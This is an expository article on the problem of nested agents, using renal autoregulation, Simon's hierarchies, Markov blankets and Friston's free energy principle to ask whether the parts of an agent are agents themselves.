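# Nested agents: whether the parts of an agent are agents themselves

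## A body and its parts: what is being asked

The problem of nested agents is whether the parts of an agent are agents themselves. It comes up in theoretical biology, philosophy and agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. A human body consists of organs, organs of cells, and cells of molecules. Many of these parts have a boundary, and many regulate something. Hardly anyone objects to calling a whole person an agent, but researchers disagree about whether a kidney, a cell or a protein is one, and about what sort of fact would settle the question.

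As a minimal starting definition, an agent is a system that acts to bring about some states rather than others. How much more a system needs to count as an agent is disputed. A part is any component of a larger system, whether or not it is an agent, and a subagent is a part that is itself an agent.

### Boundary, control and agency

Arguments about nested agents often treat three questions as one: where the part ends and the rest begins, whether the part controls anything, and whether it is an agent. Answering one does not settle the others. A pebble has a clear boundary but controls nothing. One of the kidney's feedback loops controls blood flow fairly well but has no boundary of its own, because its sensor is in the wall of a urine-forming tube and its muscle is in the wall of an artery. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, but most people would hesitate to call it an agent,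 although it is not obvious what the thin definition leaves out.

Being a part is also relative to a whole. Smithe and Gavranović (2019), in *Behavioral Mereology*, explain a formal theory of parthood by Fong, Myers and Spivak in which every behaviour of a part has to arise from some behaviour of the whole. For example, whatever a rabbit's heart does, it does as part of something the rabbit is doing. The same object may behave differently when cut off from the whole, and an unborn rabbit stops being a part of its mother at birth. Bicycle pedals fit this definition as well as hearts do, so it doesn't settle whether a part is an agent.

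Five cases make the three questions concrete. Four of them sit inside one another, and the thermostat is there as a non-living comparison.

| Case | What it senses | What it acts through | What stays near a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human body | Stretch in the large arteries | Heart, blood vessels, salt and water loss | Arterial pressure |
| Kidney | Pressure in its small arteries, salt in its tubes | Width of the small arteries | Its own blood flow and filtration |
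| Kidney cell (a muscle cell in the wall of a small artery) | Stretch of its membrane | Contraction | Tension in the artery wall |
| Ion-channel protein in that cell's membrane | Stretch | Opening a pore | Nothing obvious |
| Household thermostat | Air temperature | A boiler | Room temperature |

### Feedback control

The thermostat is the simplest of the five. Someone turns the dial to 20 °C, the set point. A thermometer, the sensor, reads 18 °C. The device compares the two temperatures and, because the room is too cold, switches on the boiler, the actuator. When the room reaches 20 °C, the device switches the boiler off. Engineers call this negative feedback because the action opposes the deviation that triggered it. *Homeostasis as the Mechanism of Evolution* lists the same ingredients for homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's word for the stability of conditions inside a living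 body: a sensor, an effector (another name for the actuator) and a negative feedback connection between them.

Control means keeping a variable near a target by sensing deviations from the target and acting to reduce them. A variable can also stay steady without being controlled. *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* uses the example of a lake, whose level rises after rain until the outflow matches the inflow and then stays constant. Nothing in the lake measures the level or compares it with a target. Physiologists call such a level a settling point, and it can be hard to distinguish from a set point on a graph of the level over time.

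### How a kidney holds its blood flow steady

According to *Shock Resuscitation*, the kidneys make up about 0.4% of body weight but receive 20–25% of the heart's output. The pressure driving this flow changes constantly with physical activity and nerve firing. In a rigid pipe, the flow would rise and fall in proportion to the pressure, but in a kidney it barely changes. Carlström, Wilcox and Arendshorst (2015) report in *Renal Autoregulation in Health and Disease* that flow holds steady from 80 to 180 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the unit used in blood pressure readings).

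Physiologists measure this performance with an autoregulatory index, the proportional change in flow divided by the proportional change in pressure. The index is 1 for a rigid pipe and 0 for a perfect regulator. Many studies of dogs, rats, rabbits and mice report values below 0.2. In one experiment on anaesthetised rats, the index stayed under 0.05 between 105 and 145 mmHg, so a 38% rise in pressure changed the flow by less than 2%. Since flow equals pressure divided by resistance, the resistance must have risen by almost the same proportion as the pressure. Most of that resistance comes from the afferent arterioles, the small arteries that lead into the kidney's filters.

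Two feedback loops narrow and widen these arterioles. The faster one, the myogenic response, works within the artery wall. Higher pressure stretches the muscle cells there, which opens ion channels (protein pores in the cell membrane). Positive charge enters and changes the voltage across the membrane, calcium then flows in through a second kind of channel, and the cell contracts. Holstein‐Rathlou and Marsh (2025), in *From blood flow to organ function*, attribute the sensing mainly to channels of the TRP (transient receptor potential) family, but Carlström's review lists other candidate proteins, so it is still unclear which protein is the sensor.

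The slower loop, tubuloglomerular feedback, runs through the fluid that the kidney has filtered. Higher pressure increases filtration, which carries more salt along the tube to a small patch of cells, the macula densa. These cells release ATP, which breaks down to adenosine, and adenosine makes the nearby arteriole contract. Filtration then falls, and so does the salt. Holstein‐Rathlou and Marsh give a response time of 5–10 seconds for the myogenic loop and 20–30 seconds for the salt loop, which is slower because the fluid has to travel along the tube. Carlström and colleagues describe a rat experiment in which the two loops show up separately. When the experimenters released a clamp on the aorta, the pressure jumped from about 95 to 110 mmHg. Roughly half of the final correction in resistance came in the first 5 seconds and another 35% over the next 10 to 20 seconds, while a third, slower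 component supplied the rest.

There is little evidence from people. In one study, doctors used a drug to lower blood pressure in ten patients with moderate hypertension and ten with severe hypertension. Blood flow to the kidneys stayed roughly stable in the moderate group but fell by about 42% in the severe group.

### Whose set point?

That question can be about where the mechanism is, what can change the level, or what benefits from the result. For the kidney, these three versions have different answers.

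Carlström and colleagues call autoregulation intrinsic to the kidney and largely independent of outside nerves and circulating hormones. A kidney on a laboratory pump still regulates its flow, though less well than it did in the animal, and it swells and handles salt poorly. Something else still has to supply the pressure. *Twenty‐four–hour normothermic perfusion of discarded human kidneys with urine recirculation* describes adjusting a pump's speed to aim for 70 to 100 mmHg.

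The rest of the body can change the level, however. Post and Vincent (2018), in *Renal autoregulation and blood pressure management in circulatory shock*, report that when experimenters increased the activity of the kidney's nerves in healthy dogs, the lowest pressure at which flow still held steady rose by more than 25 mmHg. In piglets that were losing blood, flow through the kidney began to follow the pressure passively while the brain's supply was still regulated, which Post and Vincent read as a way of diverting blood to more vital organs. In rats at 28 °C, the tone of the kidney's vessels doubled, which *Effect of nitric oxide on renal autoregulation during hypothermia in the rat* attributes mainly to a resetting of autoregulation. *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* contrasts cruise control, which a driver can tune, with physiological set points, which it calls fixed. That contrast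 looks too sharp for the kidney, since nerves and temperature can adjust its regulation somewhat as a driver adjusts cruise control.

Edwards and Kurtcuoglu (2022), in *Renal blood flow and oxygenation*, point out that the kidneys receive more blood than their own metabolism needs and extract only 10–15% of the oxygen in it. The surplus is for filtering, which benefits the whole body by keeping its blood clean. The kidney also benefits directly in one way, because steady flow protects its delicate filters from bursts of high pressure.

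The kidney offsets the effects of changes in arterial pressure on itself, but it also helps the body keep that pressure steady. Cells next to the afferent arteriole release the enzyme renin when the pressure there falls below a threshold, which *Alterations to Kidney Physiology during Cardiopulmonary Bypass* gives as 70–90 mmHg. Renin starts a chain of reactions that narrows blood vessels throughout the body and raises arterial pressure again. The kidney is therefore both a controller itself and a component of a larger one.

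Perhaps there is no set point in the sense of a stored number. The computer model in *Modeling renal autoregulation in a hemodynamic, first‐trimester gestational model* has an explicit operating point for the salt loop, a filtration rate of 149 ml per minute. In living tissue the corresponding value may be only the point where opposing processes balance, as in the lake, but with real sensors in the loop. *Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point* raises similar doubts about haemoglobin.

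### Where the idea of nested layers comes from

In *The architecture of complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and later Nobel laureate, gave the classic account of why complicated things come in layers. He argued that complex systems tend to be hierarchies, meaning systems that divide into subsystems, which divide again. Hierarchy in this sense involves no chain of command. Mie Augier and Simon later compared such a hierarchy to a set of Chinese boxes, in a commentary quoted in Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems*.

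Simon's argument from evolution is a parable. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces if he is interrupted before finishing. Hora first makes stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch, which makes 111 assemblies in all. When interrupted, Hora loses only the assembly in hand. If each step has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being interrupted, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch and Hora about 1,170, so Hora is some 2,000 times as fast. Simon's own figure was 4,000. According to reading questions from MIT, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch noticed that his calculation was faulty, but it was off by only a factor of two.

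The parable explains why stable parts within parts should be common wherever complicated things had to grow out of simple ones. It does not show that the parts are agents, since Hora's sub-assemblies only hold together.

Simon's second idea, near-decomposability, helps locate the boundaries between parts. A system is nearly decomposable when interactions within each subsystem are much stronger than those between subsystems. In a building with well-insulated rooms, for example, the temperature within each room evens out in a few minutes, almost independently of the other rooms, but the rooms take hours to approach a common temperature. A part's boundary is then where interactions become weak, which is a matter of degree and depends on the timescale. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's essay, thought Simon a little optimistic, because connections that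 cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear and hard to predict. The kidney's nerves and the renin system are such connections, and they matter a great deal during a haemorrhage.

The writer Arthur Koestler took up Simon's watchmakers and called the parts holons, from the Greek *holos* (whole) and a suffix for a part. A holon is a whole in itself and a part of something larger. Koestler introduced the word in *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967) and developed the idea in *Some general properties of self-regulating open hierarchic order (SOHO)* (1969). In his account, holons have a self-assertive tendency, which keeps them distinct, and an integrative tendency, which makes them work as parts. This comes closer to agency than anything in Simon's argument, but the two tendencies are descriptive labels, without a test for whether a given part has them.

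Statistics provided a more precise way to draw boundaries. In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term Markov blanket for a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent. A cell membrane is the usual example. Salt, hormones and mechanical pressure outside the cell affect its interior only by changing the membrane, such as by opening a channel, occupying a receptor or stretching the surface. If we knew the membrane's complete state, learning more about the fluid outside would not improve a guess about the chemistry inside. The same holds in the other direction. A blanket is defined by information and need not be a physical barrier, so one can also look for blankets around organs or groups of people. A blanket doesn't have to control anything either. Pearl devised the concept for reasoning about probabilities, and its use as a mark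 of living or acting things came later.

Several answers to the question of agency are now in play:

- Supporters of the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's account of systems that persist behind a Markov blanket, hold that every layer with such a blanket is an agent to some degree.
- Some biologists count a part as an agent when it solves problems of its own, and look to experiments on cells and tissues for evidence.
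- The organisational and enactive tradition reserves the word for systems that produce and maintain the processes and boundaries on which their own existence depends.
- On another view a part is an agent when describing it as one predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do.
- Researchers in agent foundations start from subagents and work out mathematically when several of them together make up a single agent.

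## How a system is divided into nested Markov blankets

The cell membrane gave an informal picture of a Markov blanket. The exact definition depends on conditional independence. Two quantities are independent when learning one tells us nothing about the other. They are conditionally independent, given a third, when this holds for someone who already knows the third. With μ (mu) for what is inside, η (eta) for what is outside and b for the blanket between them, the condition is

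p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

where the bar means "given". For any fixed b, the probability of a combination of inside and outside is the product of the two separate probabilities.

### Parents, children and other parents

Pearl worked with directed graphs, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables that affect it), its children (the variables it affects) and the other parents of its children, as summarized in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019).

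A variable's Markov blanket also includes the other parents of its children, because once we know an effect, we can learn something about one cause from the other. Suppose that a stretched wall and adenosine can each narrow an arteriole, and that these two causes are independent. A physiologist who finds a narrow arteriole with hardly any stretch in its wall will suspect adenosine. The blanket of adenosine therefore has to include stretch, even though no arrow joins them.

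The algebra gives the same answer. In a graph without loops, the probability of everything together is a product with one factor per variable, namely the probability of that variable given its parents. If salt raises adenosine, the product is

p(salt) × p(stretch) × p(adenosine | salt) × p(width | adenosine, stretch)

Adenosine appears in only two of these factors. The others cancel when we compute the probability of adenosine given everything else, so that probability depends only on salt (adenosine's parent), width (its child) and stretch (width's other parent).

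A real kidney has loops, since the width of the arteriole changes filtration, and filtration changes the salt. Giving each variable a separate node for every moment removes the loops, because the width at one moment then affects the salt some seconds later. But *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) points out that the blankets in such a graph, which links states at different times, are not the blankets of the system's long-run statistics. The free energy literature concerns the long-run statistics, so it starts from equations of motion instead.

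### Four groups of states

Friston sorts the variables of a system into external, sensory, active and internal states. Sensory and active states together form the blanket, and the blanket and internal states together form a particle. What defines the groups is which of them may directly influence which:

| Direct influence of | on external | on sensory | on active | on internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
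| External states | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sensory states | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Active states | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Internal states | no | no | yes | yes |

A "yes" means only that the influence may exist. The four "no" entries create the boundary, because they mean that the inside and the outside can influence each other only through the blanket. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) explains that the blanket has two parts because this is the smallest division that allows one-way influence between the blanket and the states on either side of it.

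*Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues, 2021) counts a neuron's receiving synapses as sensory states, and its axon and terminals as active states. In the kidney's muscle cell, the stretch-sensitive channels would be sensory and the pull of the contractile filaments active. Contraction relieves the stretch, which is consistent with the table, where active states may influence sensory ones. But the division fits the cell only roughly. The cell's length can't be an active state, since blood pressure acts on it directly, and a channel that calcium inside the cell could close would not be purely sensory.

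Each state also has to stay in the same part of the division for as long as the description applies. Friston admits that a candle flame doesn't fit this assumption easily, because its gas molecules constantly come and go.

The division is a definition. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, call it a stipulation of what it means to be a thing, and deny that it is a metaphysical claim about what things really are. They note that "system" in this literature usually means a particle together with its surroundings, so if the particle is a kidney cell, the system is the cell plus everything around it.

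### Two meanings of "blanket"

Writers in this field use "blanket" both for a pattern of direct causal influence and for a pattern in long-run statistics. A system with one of these patterns doesn't necessarily have the other.

The equations of motion describe these pushes. Each state has one equation, which gives its rate of change as a function of the states that influence it, plus random noise. These equations give a coupling matrix, called the Jacobian. Its entry for a pair of states is how much the first state's rate of change alters when the second increases slightly. If the entry is zero, the second state does not directly push the first. Coupling is sparse when many entries are zero, and each "no" in the table above corresponds to a block of zeros in this matrix.

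Conditional independence is a property of the steady-state distribution, which is the share of time the system spends in each configuration in the long run. To find it, one uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative logarithm of the probability. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), a zero in the Hessian implies conditional independence. If the distribution is Gaussian (a bell curve in several dimensions), the Hessian is constant and is called the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the matrix of variances and covariances.

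Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2020), in *Parcels and particles*, connect the two matrices with a formula:

J = (Q − Γ) H

Here J is the coupling matrix, H is the Hessian and Γ (gamma) is the strength of the noise. Q is the circulating flow, which keeps the system moving among equally probable configurations, as a frictionless pendulum keeps swinging. If there is no circulation and the noise is equally strong everywhere, J is H times a negative number. J and H then have zeros in the same places, so the two meanings of "blanket" agree.

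Without circulation, the coupling matrix has to be symmetric, so any state that influences another is influenced equally in return. Since internal states may not influence sensory ones, sensory states could not influence internal ones either. Likewise, active states could not influence external ones. The direct influences that give sensory and active states their names therefore require circulation. But circulation also allows the pattern of coupling to differ from the pattern of conditional independence. How often this happens is disputed. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) argues that sparse connections don't guarantee a blanket in systems with circulation, and *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) finds that they imply one only in certain cases.

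### A worked example with three variables

The simplest case has one internal variable μ, one blanket variable b and one external variable η, each with mean zero. Their joint distribution is Gaussian. This table shows its precision matrix on the left and the inverse of that matrix, the covariance matrix, on the right.

| | Precision with μ | with b | with η | Covariance with μ | with b | with η |
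|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| b | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| η | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The precision matrix has a zero in the entry for μ and η, but the covariance matrix has no zeros. The covariance of μ and η is 0.25, and each has a variance of 0.75, so their correlation is one third. If we learn that η is 3, our best guess for μ rises from 0 to 1.

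Now suppose that we also learn b. The covariance that remains between μ and η is their original covariance minus the part that runs through b:

0.25 − (0.5 × 0.5) / 1 = 0

Once we know b, the best guess for μ is half of b, whatever η is. If b turns out to be 0, the guess goes back to 0, even if we had already learned η. The variance of μ is 0.75 when we know neither η nor b, about 0.67 when we know only η, and 0.5 when we know b, whether or not we also know η.

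The zero in the precision matrix has this effect because of how it enters the probability, which is proportional to

exp(−(μ² + b² + η² − μb − bη))

No term in the exponent multiplies μ by η. For a fixed b, the exponent is therefore a sum of one part that contains only μ and one that contains only η, so the probability is a product of a function of μ and a function of η, as the definition requires.

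Someone who recorded only correlations would find all three variables linked and see no boundary. Friston and colleagues likewise distinguish functional connectivity (measurable correlations) from effective connectivity (directed influence) in brain research. A search for blankets has to use effective connectivity or the precision matrix.

Three beads on springs would behave in exactly this way. Put them in a row between two walls, with identical springs joining each bead to the next and the end beads to the walls, and let the molecules of a thick liquid jostle them. In suitable units, the displacements of the beads obey these equations:

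- rate of change of μ = −2μ + b + noise
- rate of change of b = μ − 2b + η + noise
- rate of change of η = b − 2η + noise

Neither end bead appears in the other's equation, and in the long run the displacements follow the distribution above. The forces between beads are equal and opposite, so there is no circulation, and the end beads, which are not directly coupled, are also conditionally independent given the middle bead. The middle bead is the single blanket variable, representing both sensory and active states. It is a Markov blanket for the left-hand bead, yet hardly anyone would call the left-hand bead an agent.

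### From one layer to the next

So far there is one boundary and no nesting. To get blankets inside blankets, Friston applies the same division over and over, using two operators. The grouping operator, G, collects states into particles. The reduction operator, R, replaces each particle by a few summary variables. One round goes as follows:

1. Build the coupling matrix for all the states at the current layer.
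2. Group the states into particles, each with a blanket and usually some internal states (G).
3. Discard the internal states, then discard the combinations of blanket states that die away fastest (R).
4. Treat the remaining combinations as the states of the next layer, and start again.

The algorithm starts with the most densely connected state and makes it the internal state of a particle, optionally along with a few strongly coupled neighbours. The parents, children and children's other parents of these internal states become the particle's blanket. The algorithm then sets the particle aside and repeats the search among the remaining states. Towards the end, often every remaining state belongs to the blanket of an earlier particle, so none can serve as an internal state. These states form particles with no internal states. The researcher chooses in advance how many internal states each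 particle should have, and a different choice produces a different division.

To reduce the system, Friston replaces the internal states with their average for each state of the blanket. He includes the effect of this average in the blanket's own equation of motion and treats departures from the average as random noise. He then finds combinations of blanket states (eigenvectors), each of which decays at its own single rate. He treats the combinations that decay quickly as noise too and keeps only the slow ones.

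The surviving combinations obey an equation of the same form as the original, so the procedure can be repeated. Physicists use a similar technique, the renormalisation group, to compare descriptions of a material at different magnifications. Friston defines a state of a particle as a combination of the blanket states of a smaller particle, whose own states are defined in the same way, so he never has to specify a bottom layer. Ramstead and colleagues apply the scheme to organisms made of organs and organs made of cells, and describe the result as blankets of blankets "all the way up, and all the way down".

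Friston demonstrates the procedure on a simulation of 128 drifting molecules. Each molecule has a position and a velocity in two dimensions and three electrochemical variables, which makes 896 states. The molecules influence one another only at short range. After one round of reduction, the procedure groups the 128 molecules into 18 larger particles, and after another round it groups these into two. Friston suggests thinking of the 18 as cells and the final two as something like a colony of bacteria. The comparison is loose, because only five of the 18 "cells" have any internal states, and only one of the final two does.

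The brain study by Friston and colleagues uses scans of one volunteer watching moving dots. They represented the brain as 1,024 small regions with one state each and estimated the coupling between them. To keep the coupling matrix sparse, they ruled out connections longer than 32 mm, then removed nearly 60% of the connections they had estimated because these added nothing to the fit. Grouping the regions gave 57 particles at the next layer, then five, then one. The five correspond roughly to the lobes of the brain, and the last covers the whole brain. One of the 57 lies over the visual cortex and has a single internal state inside a blanket of 29 active and 44 sensory states.

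### Why larger layers are slower

A blanket with two states shows where the slowing comes from. Suppose each state would decay at a rate of 3 per second on its own, but also pushes the other in its own direction at a rate of 2 per second. If both are raised equally, each slows the other's decay, so the disturbance decays at only 3 − 2 = 1 per second. The rate rises to 3 + 2 = 5 per second if one is raised and the other lowered by the same amount, because each then speeds up the other's decay. Reduction keeps the sum of the two states, which decays slowly, and drops their difference, which decays quickly.

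The average of 1 and 5 is 3, the same as the average decay rate of the original two states. Recombining the states leaves their average rate unchanged for any matrix, so discarding the fast combinations must leave a set that is slower on average than the original. In the example, the time constant, which is the time a disturbance takes to shrink to about 37% of its size, rises from a third of a second to one second. If two such particles then push each other weakly, at a rate of 0.2, their joint slow combination decays at 0.8 per second, and the time constant rises to 1.25 seconds. Each new state also spreads over all the blanket states of a particle, so it covers more space than the states beneath it.

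Simon's building with insulated rooms works the same way. Describing the whole building requires only the average temperature of each room, and these averages are the slow combinations that reduction would keep.

In the brain data, the time constants were about one second for the small lumps and about ten seconds for the whole brain. Friston and colleagues fitted a line through all four layers and found that each step up multiplied the time constant by 2.37 and the size by 2.13. They then extended the line far beyond the data. It gives a time constant of 0.38 milliseconds at 4 micrometres, which they compare to the spines on a nerve cell, and about three hours at 15 metres, which they compare to a dinner party for six.

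The layers were bound to get slower because the procedure discards fast activity. The data could show only how much slower they got, and one volunteer is weak evidence for that. The one-second time constants are also shorter than the 3.22 seconds between scans, so they depend heavily on the fitted model. Some combinations at the higher layers came out as growing instead of decaying. Real activity can't grow without limit, and Friston and colleagues attribute this result to their linear approximation.

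### What the layer above contains

After reduction, the next layer contains only the slow behaviour of each part's blanket, so two parts whose blankets behave alike are interchangeable there, whatever goes on inside them. If a machine took in blood, returned it clean, and released renin under the same conditions as a kidney, the equations for the rest of the body would be the same with either one in place. They would also be the same whether the level of blood flow came from a stored target, from opposing processes in balance, or from an engineer's program.

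Friston describes zooming in from the solar system to a planet, then to a city and its commuters. The position, velocity and irradiation of each body are enough to describe the motion of the planets, so the commuters are left out along with the rest of the planet's internal states. Yet commuters are agents by almost anyone's standard. A part can therefore be an agent, or be full of them, without this showing in the layer above. A part can also appear in the layer above and have no internal states at all, like 13 of the 18 simulated cells.

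The label "active" isn't evidence of agency either. It marks blanket states that the outside doesn't influence directly, whether or not they bring about one outcome rather than another. In the brain study, the single particle that covers the whole brain has eight internal states, 24 sensory states and no active ones, even though the brain plays a part in action.

Treating departures from the average internal state as noise is accurate only if they fade quickly compared with changes in the blanket. A muscle cell that kept a long-lasting record of past stretching, for example, would respond differently to the same stretch on different days, and the reduced equations would miss this effect of memory. Friston suggests in a footnote that one could refine the average by taking into account how the blanket's state is changing as well as its present value. Memory is a weak sign of agency, though,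 since a mattress that stays dented after someone has slept on it has memory too.

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, treats finding an entity and showing that it is an agent as separate tasks. Following earlier literature, he takes agents to be entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. He identifies entities without using Markov blankets, by looking for patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. He notes that soap bubbles have this property but are not agents. He defines action and perception for entities identified this way, but leaves the pursuit of goals for later work.

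Of the three questions about boundary, control and agency, nested blankets offer an answer to the first, where a part ends, but leave open whether the part controls anything. Supporters of the free energy principle still believe that having a blanket is enough for agency, because they interpret a particle's internal states as guesses about what lies outside it.

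## The view that every layer with a Markov blanket is an agent to some degree

The case for this view starts from persistence. A drop of ink in a glass of water spreads until it can't be distinguished from the water, while a living cell in a suitable fluid keeps its salt, shape and boundary. Ramstead and colleagues observe that living creatures keep returning to roughly the same states, and add that a thing must have some form of conditional independence from the rest of the world to exist as a system. The Markov blanket expresses that independence. The free energy principle is meant to describe how the thing behind the blanket stays in its usual states.

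### Surprise, perception and action

Information theorists measure how unusual a state is by its surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability. Using natural logarithms, a state with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of 6.9. A fish on dry land is in a surprising state for a fish, whether or not it notices. A thing's average surprise over time is its entropy, which measures how widely it strays among possible states, so anything that lasts has to keep its average surprise low.

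To compute surprise directly, one would have to add up every outside circumstance that could have produced the present state of the blanket. Internal states have no access to those circumstances. Free energy is a substitute:

free energy = −ln p(s, a) + D[ q(η) ‖ p(η | s, a) ]

The first term is the surprise of the sensory states s and active states a. The second compares two probability distributions over the external states η. The distribution p(η | s, a) is what someone who knew the blanket's state should conclude about the outside. The distribution q(η) is a guess whose parameters are the internal states μ, just as a bell curve's parameters are its mean and variance. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive when they differ. Surprise therefore can't exceed free energy, so keeping free energy low limits surprise. Rearranging the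 sum gives a form that requires only the guess, the blanket's present state and a generative model, which is a set of probabilities for how outside causes produce sensations.

Internal states appear only in the second term, so changing them can bring the guess closer to the right conclusion but leaves the surprise as it was. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) calls such changes perception. Lowering the surprise itself requires a change in the blanket. Active states can cause one by altering the world and therefore the sensations it produces, which the paper calls action. Perception and action together are called active inference. A lizard whose skin is colder than predicted can revise its estimate of the weather (perception) or walk into the sun (action).

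In this vocabulary, a set point is a prediction. The kidney's muscle cell predicts a certain stretch. Any stretch beyond that is a prediction error, which the cell removes by contracting until the prediction is true. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, compare the resulting equations with the behaviour of a thermostat. But in these terms a set point is no different from a settling point, because a lake whose level stays near one value is also in its usual state.

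The formula applies even to the three beads on springs. When the middle bead is at 2, the left-hand and right-hand beads each have an average position of 1, with a variance of 0.5. We can therefore treat the left-hand bead's position as a guess about the right-hand bead's position. If the left-hand bead is at 0, the surprise of the middle bead's position is 2.92 and the divergence is 1, so the free energy is 3.92. If the left-hand bead moves to 1, the divergence falls to 0 and the free energy falls to 2.92. The free energy can then fall further only if the middle bead moves.

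In general, the free energy of this arrangement is a constant plus

b²/2 + (μ − b/2)²

and its slope, as μ changes, is 2μ − b. The equation of motion for the left-hand bead was −2μ + b plus noise. Apart from the noise, then, the bead slides down the slope of free energy, and the springs alone make it do so. "Inference" here is a second description of the same mechanics. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) makes the general claim that one can read particles as tracking their environments through their blankets.

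Friston and colleagues openly define the guess as the correct conclusion that goes with the most likely internal path, so that path minimises free energy by construction. The definition works if different histories of the blanket lead to different internal histories, each of which can then stand for one conclusion. They also ask whether minimising free energy explains what goes on inside or only describes it. They answer that we can say only that the internal states look as if they were inferring the outside, because the blanket hides those states from observers. A physiologist can measure the inside of a muscle cell with a fine electrode, but would find only voltages and concentrations, and describing them in terms of guesses would still be optional.

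### From one agent to agents within agents

Kirchhoff and colleagues conclude that any system with a Markov blanket is "some rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'", which works to gather evidence for its own existence. We can tell the organs in a body apart, so each exists as a separate system and therefore has a blanket, and the same is true of the cells in an organ. Small particles can make up the internal and blanket states of a larger one, as in Friston's coarse-graining procedure, and the larger one then minimises free energy too. The result is blankets of blankets, from DNA and the compartments inside cells up to whole organisms and their surroundings.

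Kirchhoff and colleagues describe the parts with two terms that Koestler used for holons, an integrative and a self-assertive tendency. In terms of blankets, a part asserts itself by maintaining its own blanket, and it integrates by serving as an internal, sensory or active state of something larger. They add that an ensemble has a blanket only if its collective behaviour feeds back on its members and constrains them. A heap of cells in a dish would presumably not meet this condition.

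A Markov blanket can extend beyond an organism's body. The water boatman, an insect, breathes under water from air bubbles that it traps with hairs on its abdomen. Kirchhoff and colleagues count the bubbles as part of its blanket because the insect could not stay in its usual states without them.

This view is appealing because one definition covers every layer, and nobody has to name the size or complexity at which agency begins. Friston and colleagues see it as a merit that the approach removes the sharp lines between physics, biology and psychology. Engineers have also taken up the idea, and *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) sets out conditions under which several coupled agents count as one. A weak point is the inference that organs have blankets because we can tell them apart. Critics reply that the blankets may be features of our models of the body rather than of the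 body itself.

### Pendulum clocks and riverbanks

A more immediate objection is that the view counts far too many things as agents. Kirchhoff and colleagues raise it themselves, using an example from Christiaan Huygens, the seventeenth-century inventor of the pendulum clock. Two pendulums hang from a beam that can move a little. Each pendulum's swing moves the beam, which moves the other pendulum, and in time the two swing in step. Clamping the beam removes the coupling.

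The beam is a Markov blanket, because once we know its motion, the motion of one pendulum gives no further information about the other. We can also infer the motion of each pendulum well from the motion of the other. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that the pendulums therefore engage in active inference, but they call it *mere* active inference and deny that it makes a system autonomous.

Autonomy requires *adaptive* active inference. A creature on a riverbank that can't swim can't jump in to find out what the water would do, because it would drown. According to Kirchhoff and colleagues, it needs a generative model with temporal depth, one that covers future states and how they depend on what the creature does. It compares jumping in with keeping away and takes the option with the lower expected free energy. Pendulums with this ability would jump from beam to beam, looking for one whose tiny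 movements showed that another pendulum was on it.

Kirchhoff and colleagues say ordinary pendulums can't do this because they form a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one, so they are confined to the present. This can't be the whole difference between pendulums and animals, because the free energy principle starts from equations of motion in which every system's next step depends on its present state plus noise. An animal's memories are part of its present state. An animal differs from a pendulum because some of its present internal states stand for things that haven't happened yet, and its actions depend on those states.

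To meet this demand, a part would need internal states that differ according to what would follow from different actions. Reacting to a disturbance would not be enough. Kirchhoff and colleagues infer that living things must have a model with temporal depth because they keep certain variables within bounds. But a thermostat keeps a variable within bounds without any model of the future. They also suggest that a lineage could come to avoid rivers through natural selection, because the members that jump in drown. In that case, an inherited reflex to back away from rivers would protect a creature just as well, and the creature would not need to compare the outcomes of different actions.

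If an agent acts to reduce uncertainty, its ideal world is so predictable that the agent has nothing left to decide. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept this consequence of their account and say that the endgame is to become a Huygens pendulum. Their example is the sea squirt, a marine animal that "eats its own brain" once it has settled on a suitable spot.

### Which particles infer their own actions

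Four years later, Friston and colleagues drew the distinction differently, sorting particles into kinds by their noise and by how their states are connected. Their equations describe whole paths through time instead of long-run averages, so they don't have to assume a steady state. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) takes the same approach.

| Kind of particle | Defining condition | How it looks from outside |
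|---|---|---|
| Inert | No active states | Nothing shows whether it infers anything |
| Active | At least some active states | Its inside can affect its surroundings |
| Conservative | Active, with negligible noise in its own states | As if it sought preferred sensations and information |
| Strange | Conservative, and its active states don't directly influence its internal states | As if it inferred its own actions |

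Friston and colleagues say that the inert class protects the theory from panpsychism, the doctrine that everything has a mind, because claims about minds can apply only to active particles. Their example of something inert is the interior of a black hole.

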